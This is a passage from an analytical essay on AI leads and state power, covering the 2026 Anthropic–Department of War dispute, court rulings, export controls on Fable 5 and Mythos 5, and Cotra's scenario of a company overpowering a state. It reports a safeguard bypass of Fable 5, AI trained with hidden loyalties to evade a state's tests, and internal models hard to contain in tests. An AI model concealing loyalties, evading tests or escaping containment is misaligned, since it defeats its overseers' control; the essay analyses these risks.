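Radio was a more serious challenge. In the late 1920s the Marconi company began sending messages between Britain and its dominions by short-wave radio, far more cheaply than the cable companies could. The cable companies lost so much traffic that the governments of Britain and the dominions supported a merger of the cable and radio businesses in 1929. Other countries could build radio stations without laying a cable across the ocean or asking Britain for a place to land one. But radio messages were easy to intercept, so Britain lost much of its ability to deny communication to others before it lost the chance to listen.

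### What carries over to AI

In each case, the supplies and organisation around a technology were harder to copy than the technology itself. The Soviet Union could steal information about the atomic bomb, but it still had to find uranium and make plutonium. Compute is AI's equivalent of Kitchener's railway, and the United States has perhaps 15 times as much of it as Europe, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*.

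Knowledge also spreads in other ways. The United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War, but resumed cooperation in the 1950s after Britain had developed its own technology. It also blocked exports of modern cryptography in the 1970s, but the methods eventually became public. The Straits Times compares frontier AI models to both technologies. The models may be too dangerous to release, like nuclear weapons, but their developers can't be sure that nobody will copy them.

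AI changes much faster than the three earlier technologies did. The Berlin blockade lasted almost eleven months, longer than the measured gaps between the best closed and open-weight models. In a similar crisis over AI, the weaker side could catch up before the crisis ended. The CIA's forecast of the Soviet bomb was wrong by almost four years, and an error of even four months could be as long as an entire AI lead. But a developer can put a new model to use much sooner than the United States could build a useful nuclear arsenal.

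Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences between AI and the early atomic bomb. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Governments can detect nuclear tests. According to History News Network, the United States discovered the first Soviet test from its traces and surprised the Soviet government by announcing it on 23 September 1949. An unreleased model leaves no comparable trace. This makes surprise more likely, so the exceptional case of Japan in 1945 may be more relevant to AI than the Berlin crisis. But the holder of a secret capability would still have to prove it was real before using it to make a demand.

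AI most resembles the cables in being privately owned. Companies run the service and set the terms for ordinary customers, but a government with jurisdiction over those companies can give them orders that they could not give one another. Unlike a cable company, which only transmitted what its customers wrote, an AI provider can train its model to refuse requests.

AI is also useful in far more kinds of work than a bomb or a rifle. Other countries did not need American atomic bombs for everyday work such as running hospitals, so the United States could not gain leverage by threatening to withdraw them. An AI provider or its government can gain leverage by threatening to withdraw AI, but carrying out the threat would lose the provider customers. Anthropic says 80% of its consumer use is outside the United States, so an American order to cut off foreign users would cost it a large part of its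 business.

One of Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for doubting nuclear threats also applies less to AI, because AI has many uses. A government can rarely justify a nuclear attack over a limited dispute, but it could delay access to a model, stop one company from using it or disrupt one port. Such threats are believable because the government would lose little by carrying them out, but they suit small demands better than large ones. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to AI threats between major powers over vital interests than to pressure over trade or technology.

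#### Are the cases picked to fit?

Anyone can support a theory about technology and power by choosing the right historical cases. Famous cases are especially likely to mislead, because people remember the technological leads that changed something and forget most of the others. Three cases cannot show how often a lead gives its holder power. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the early atomic age is in some ways a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how leaders reasoned and responded to information, and giving less weight to how events turned out.

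Some well-known cases would support a more sceptical view. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete. But Britain owned more of those older ships than anyone else, and Germany had its own ship of the new type within about three years. Other cases would weaken that view. The Spanish conquistadors, whom Hendrycks and colleagues compare with a state that has a monopoly on superintelligence, won far more than the United States did with the bomb. But they also had many local allies, and European diseases killed a large part of the population they fought.

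A fair test would list technological leads when they began, before the results were known, and then count how many gave their holders what they wanted. Sechser and Fuhrmann came closer to this for nuclear weapons than a collection of famous crises could, because they included failed threats and threats by states without the bomb. The three cases can still disprove universal rules. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin when only the United States had the bomb, so sole possession of the most powerful weapon does not always prevent a challenge. Ethiopia's victory over Italy at Adwa shows that an industrial country can lose to a poorer one that has found other arms suppliers.

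## A provider against its own government

The British cable companies let the state censor their lines in wartime. Some firms that supply armies today have instead set their own limits on how armies may use their products, first with satellite links in Ukraine and then with AI in the United States.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian troops used its portable terminals to direct artillery and fly drones, and no other network could have replaced it.

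In September 2022, the Ukrainians asked Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused because he feared a much larger war. Starlink had not been working around Crimea, although the Ukrainians thought it was. Musk later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from offering service there without government approval. The well-known story that he switched Starlink off to stop the attack comes from an excerpt of Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) in The Washington Post. Isaacson corrected it within days.

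Reuters reported a separate event in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (2025). It said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, and that at least a hundred terminals lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Reuters's sources are unnamed, so the evidence for this shutdown is weaker than the evidence for the refusal over Crimea, which Musk confirmed.

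SpaceX had technical control over every terminal because it could decide where the service worked. It had few contractual duties to Ukraine, since donors and foreign governments had paid for many of the terminals. The US Department of Defense did not announce its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine until June 2023. Anthropic was in nearly the opposite position in 2026. Its contract limited what the US military could do with Claude, but the company could not switch Claude off.

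### How Anthropic and the Department of War fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months, cleared it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

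That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

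Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also thought that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

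Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he threatened, the department might declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

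The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before others. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the military a version of Claude without the two limits. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court had to rule on these arguments.

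On 26 February, Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not in good conscience agree to the department's terms. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that needed time to replace it six months, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

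Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains, one used a narrow law that protects the department's national security systems, and the other used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers federal procurement more widely. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It received the notices on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

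### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on almost every claim. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government had largely abandoned that argument by the time of the judgment. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to the model once the department had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

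On the free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. The California court held that the government had not proved this. The department had accepted the two limits for about two years and repeatedly praised Claude. No document mentioned Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic.

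Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond before acting, and that the designation broke the law it relied on. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. According to the law firm Jones Walker, her judgment removed restrictions on Anthropic's unrelated commercial business, but the government can still prefer other suppliers contract by contract. The judgment did not require the department to buy from Anthropic.

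The government's complaint about a veto had some basis. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic offered exceptions to its two limits if the department asked for permission in real time. Commanders can plan around a fixed ban, but under a system of exceptions, a company executive would have had to approve a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in military decisions.

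### The appeals court's decision

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed Anthropic's financial losses against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

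FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority did not think manipulation required a bad motive. Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports, but considered what the company did more important than why it did it.

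The majority's main concern was that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model. A defence system that used Claude might then "fail to engage", according to the opinion as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges noted that Claude had already refused some government requests. They also cited a disagreement about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to evidence in the California case, an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the department before the designations that the company did not object.

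Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

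#### How far the rulings conflict

The law in the California case refers to an "adversary", not to "any person", which explains why the courts disagreed about supply chain risk but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. They may have disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the public orders of 27 February, including the ban on any business with military contractors. The government could have had a legitimate reason to stop buying Claude and still have gone further to punish Anthropic.

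The two courts' accounts of Anthropic's technical control are easier to reconcile, because Lin was considering the model already in use and the D.C. Circuit was mainly concerned with how Anthropic might train the next one. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the government had changed its argument from one concern to the other. According to the California record, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone can use it in operations, so a new version does not install itself like an ordinary software update.

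The D.C. Circuit's concern about hidden limits therefore depends on how well those tests work. The record in California did not explain why the tests would miss a limit that Anthropic had concealed. Any developer could hide one, and a company that openly states what its model will refuse is easier to plan around than one that says nothing. Still, a company that has refused two uses has a known reason to train its model against them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This describes dependence accurately, but it applies to every supplier of a model that the military cannot easily replace.

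On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements about the law point to a narrower purpose.

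On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

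### What each side controlled

Anthropic's contract gave it a say over how the department used Claude, but the government had much stronger means of applying pressure.

| | Technical control | Contractual control | Legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could train limits into future models; could not see, change or stop a deployed one | Could forbid uses and refuse new terms | None, but could ask courts to restrain the government |
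| The department and its contractors | Ran the deployed model and tested new ones | Could demand different terms or buy elsewhere | The department could exclude a supplier on grounds of national security |
| The president | Depended on agencies and companies to carry out orders | Could direct agencies to end their contracts | Could order agencies to stop using a product and compel some production |

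The department failed to make Anthropic accept its clause, and Anthropic lost the department as a customer on the terms it wanted. By Dahl's measure, each had little power over the other on this question, although both could cause harm.

The government probably had more effect on other companies. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with doubts about continuing to work together. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Suppliers that saw this had a strong reason to accept the clause without argument.

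Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits, but the department still wanted its consent, probably because the department needed future models and the cooperation of contractors who would not want to break an agreement. A contractual limit on a model that the customer runs therefore works best when the customer expects to need the supplier again or is unwilling to break the law.

### If there were no other supplier

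Hegseth could threaten to exclude Anthropic because other companies had similar models. If they hadn't, carrying out the threat would have hurt the department itself. In Emerson's terms, the department would have depended much more on Anthropic. It would have had to give in, force the company to cooperate or manage without the best available model.

Lin regarded Hegseth's two threats as inconsistent. A government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to supply its army. The threats are more consistent if the government mainly feared depending on the supplier. The more essential a supplier is, the more damage its refusal can do, which gives a government more reason either to replace it or to take away its right to refuse.

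The Defense Production Act would probably work better for an existing model than for a future one. The government could use a model as soon as a change in the agreement removed the contractual limit, but removing refusals that Anthropic had trained into a model would take skilled staff, who might resign or do the work badly. A company with a long lead could therefore lose control of its present model and still have considerable influence over later ones.

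The government's interest in Mythos Preview gives a limited test of how a lead affects bargaining. Anthropic announced the model in April, when no public model could match it at cyberattacks. The government was still defending its designations in court, but White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on the model. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. These events are consistent with the government being less willing to exclude a supplier it could not replace. However, Lin had temporarily blocked the wider ban on 26 March, so agencies also had more legal freedom to deal with Anthropic than a month earlier.

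### Could a leading company overpower a state?

A much longer lead might put a company beyond the reach of any such pressure. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this could happen if AI systems take over AI research. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Developers already need it to repair software flaws as fast as other models can find them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, and police to stop drone attacks. Eventually, armies could depend on it completely.

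At present, a government can use one company's models to protect itself against another's, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of one another. Cotra expects that to change if AI greatly accelerates research, since a few months' lead would then mean a much larger difference in ability. In the extreme case, the only defense against the leading company's AI would be that same AI.

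Cotra describes two ways the company could then gain power over a state. It could train its AI to follow the company's values or its chief executive's orders, then sell that AI to the police and the army. It could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Both possibilities depend on how quickly AI improves once it can do research as well as people can. Cotra acknowledges this, and does not claim that a company could defeat a state today. There is already good evidence from cybersecurity that defenders need AI. The weapons scenario is less certain, because a company would still have to build and test the weapons without the government noticing. A company that sold AI to the state would avoid that problem, but would have to hide its system's real loyalties from the state's tests. Cotra's worry here resembles the D.C. Circuit's concern about Claude,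 although she has in mind a system whose capabilities far exceed its customer's ability to check it.

#### Two proposed rules

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two other rules:

1. A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
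2. A company must train its models to obey the law, not the company, and have controls that stop anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise.

An independent body would have to check that companies followed both rules.

The sale rule would prevent a company from being the only one with access to its best model. It would also let competitors use that model for their own research, which could shorten the company's lead. But the company could still have far more compute than its customers. If it kept 80% of its computing capacity and sold the other 20%, it could run four times as many copies of the model as all its customers together. When a model is useful for research but too dangerous to sell, the rule would force the company to either stop using it internally or give others access to its dangerous abilities.

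The rule on obeying the law would make it harder for a chief executive to turn the company's AI against the state. But it would not have settled the dispute over Claude, because the department wanted to decide for itself which uses were lawful, and a model trained to obey the law would sometimes have to decide that too. Under the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of FASCSA, a developer could also become a supply chain risk by training its model to refuse unlawful orders, if any trained refusal counts as manipulation. The secretary would still have to decide that the risk justified exclusion, and Congress could write an exception for refusals the law requires.

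### Whether governments would take control first

A commenter called Linch replied to Cotra that a state is much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than to be overpowered by one. In Linch's view, this would give the executive branch a great deal of control over which models companies release and what values they train into them. Linch did not find this reassuring, because it would concentrate power in the government instead.

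The reply is strong. A company's data centres need electricity and stand on land where a government can send police, and its executives can go to prison. The US government also showed in 2026 that it was willing to act quickly. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act less than six months after the negotiations began, and the Commerce Department later used an export directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

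The US government has taken over essential private businesses before. It ran the railways from December 1917 until March 1920 under a law Congress had passed in 1916, and left most of their managers in place. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore be in a much stronger legal position with authority from Congress.

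A government can control much of what an AI company does without owning it. It can place compulsory orders, require licences for new models or put officials in the company's laboratories. These measures leave the existing staff to run the systems, which is useful because a government that seized the data centres and weights would still need people who knew how to train the next model.

Speed is the weak point in the argument that governments would act first. Lin issued her temporary order 27 days after the president's announcement, and the D.C. Circuit took 206 days to rule on the designation of 3 March, which is longer than most of the measured gaps between leading models and their followers. A president can act faster than a court, but only after learning of a reason to act. If a company's AI improved very quickly and the company kept it private, officials might recognise the danger too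 late. At the pace of improvement measured so far, they would probably have time to act.

Nationalisation would also leave the source of the power in place, because whoever controlled the leading AI system would have similar advantages over people who could not match it or do without it. A president who controlled it would also command the police and the army. When a government has several private suppliers, those companies can refuse its demands, as Anthropic did. If the government owned the only leading developer, only officials and staff could refuse, and it could dismiss them.

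### Who commands the company

If a company can refuse a government's demands, people inside the company decide when to do so. Anthropic described who those people are when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) explains the arrangement.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold shares in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. On almost all other matters put to shareholders, a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through a separate company, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control over Anthropic, however many shares they buy.

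The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can keep this vote when they do. Doing so would give them less reason to put profit above safety, but they would also bear less of the financial cost of a bad decision. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the rules that give it this power can change.

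The special share gives a small group of named people power that is harder to transfer than an ordinary executive's. A new chief executive would inherit the company's models and contracts, but not the founders' 50.1%. The trust's power is more like that of an office, since it passes to new trustees. Neither the founders nor the trustees answer to voters, which is the strongest argument for Hegseth's objection to a veto by technology executives. Anthropic replies that it claimed only a right to decide what it would sell and on what terms, not a right to run the military.

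Founders have kept control at other technology companies too. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Anthropic instead divides power between its founders and a trust, which could restrain each other if they disagreed. The trust could elect directors willing to replace the chief executive, and the founders could block many decisions that need a shareholder vote. If the founders and the trust agreed, few people inside the company could stop them through a vote.

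Formal votes do not settle every dispute about who runs a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, who had no vote, then threatened to leave, many for jobs that Microsoft had offered them. The company could not work without them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

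#### Models that stay inside the company

Control over an AI company matters more if its best models never reach customers. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

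A company that keeps a dangerous model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it. But this also creates the exclusive access that Cotra wants to prevent, since only the company could use the model for research or to build better models. A government might then not know what it needed to defend against. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A company might avoid some of these problems by letting independent testers and selected government experts examine a model that it does not sell. Outsiders would then learn what the model can do without everyone gaining its capabilities, but they would not be able to use it as fully as the company can. The government would also have to be able to act on what the testers found.

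Companies' own rules may not cover internal use well. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policies, that one of the company's safety frameworks has no binding rules on models it uses internally. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including its delay in releasing Mythos and its dispute with the Department of War. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept large losses, but past decisions do not bind the people who will run the company later.

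If a model stays private, employees may be the only people who know enough to object to how the company uses it. OpenAI's staff were able to reverse a board decision in 2023 because the company needed nearly all of them. Employees would have less influence over a company whose models could do most of their work.

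## Countries that rely on foreign models

When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms, the department could turn to other American suppliers. A foreign government in a dispute with Washington may not have that choice, because every American developer is subject to the same US law. In June 2026, governments that had no dispute with Anthropic lost access to its two newest models overnight.

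### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States were exempt. Anthropic could not separate out the foreign users, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

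On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

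Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations, and said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners in the United States and abroad. A foreign bank or power company might therefore still have to wait for the US government's approval, even without a licence requirement.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

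The government did not publish the letter, so the first commentators had to guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested a power to control exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and it cited two other provisions, as both Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explain:

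1. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
2. Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code's Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services would use the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg article in News Times, said Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, because he named the general risk that the regulation covers but did not explain how these models created it.

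Both provisions apply to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question is an export. The regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

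The department could argue that access to a model amounts to a release because a rival can distil the model by training another on its answers. The Harvard essay replies that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That argument would support a ban on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

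The government therefore has a strong legal case for restricting the weights, but a weak one for restricting ordinary use of the model. Its case for a worldwide ban is even weaker, because section 744.22 covers only a short list of countries.

Anthropic complied with the order the same day. It would have risked penalties by waiting for a court to settle these doubts. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked the department whether it had consulted other agencies as the 2018 law requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the kind of letter used for the order needed no such review.

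### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler said the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risk.

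A group linked to China reportedly gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press pointed out that the report came from a single source.

Anthropic said the problem was much smaller. Amazon's method had made Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a finding this narrow justified recalling a model, almost no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

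Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but they are specific enough for others to check. The accounts from Sacks and Kessler contain no comparable technical detail. If the results are right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. The government could still reasonably have worried that a similar method would unlock more dangerous abilities, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model.

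Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises built on nearly two years of cooperation, so not all of them can be attributed to the order.

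The order probably affected other developers too. DW reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after the government asked it to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow it.

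### How serious the interruption was

The June order took effect within hours. It was a mild test of what a cutoff can do, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models.

If the customer in the earlier invented example could return at once to a model 80% as good, 18 days without the best model would cost it about $1.2 million. When switching took three months, the first-year cost was $48 million.

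Some customers were worse off than this calculation suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had already built the new models into their work had to stop mid-task. People who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access, and customers usually had no claim under their contracts.

A longer order covering every leading American model would do far more damage abroad than the June order did, but it would also do much more harm in the United States. The June order already hurt American users, and over 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. If providers learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order could spare Americans, and the government would then face less pressure at home to end it quickly.

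### How other governments responded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that the episode showed the danger of "over-reliance on certain models". According to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he thought nobody had done anything wrong so far, but governments would be wrong not to diversify. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, a former central banker, compared the situation to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

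The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about unequal access. French President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed the US government's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, Newsday (2026) reported. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said all democratic countries should have access to such models to protect their critical systems, according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026).

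The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. According to a diplomatic source in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, much of the discussion took place with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Macron expected progress within weeks. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that the leaders' joint statement asked officials and experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

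Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 through an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. None of Anthropic's published commitments gives another government a say in the next decision. The list of partners approved on 26 June put the trusted-partner idea into practice, but the US government alone decided who was on it.

The legal scholar Théodore Christakis objected to the widespread description of the order as a "kill switch" against Europe. He argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably a response, sensible or not, to a security problem. This reading of the government's motives is fair, since the order covered foreigners of every nationality. But European customers still lost access to the models, and a government that did want to put pressure on Europe could use the same power.

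### Compute and the cost of catching up

Countries depend on foreign models mainly because few have the computing power to train their own. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Center for a New American Security, report that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI and produced all 50 top-ranked general models. Epoch AI's figures suggest that most of this compute is American.

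China makes frontier models but depends on foreign chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a much broader system with three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes would have had almost no access, and the rest would have faced a limit on the computing power they could import. The system would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the plan that May, before its main requirements took effect.

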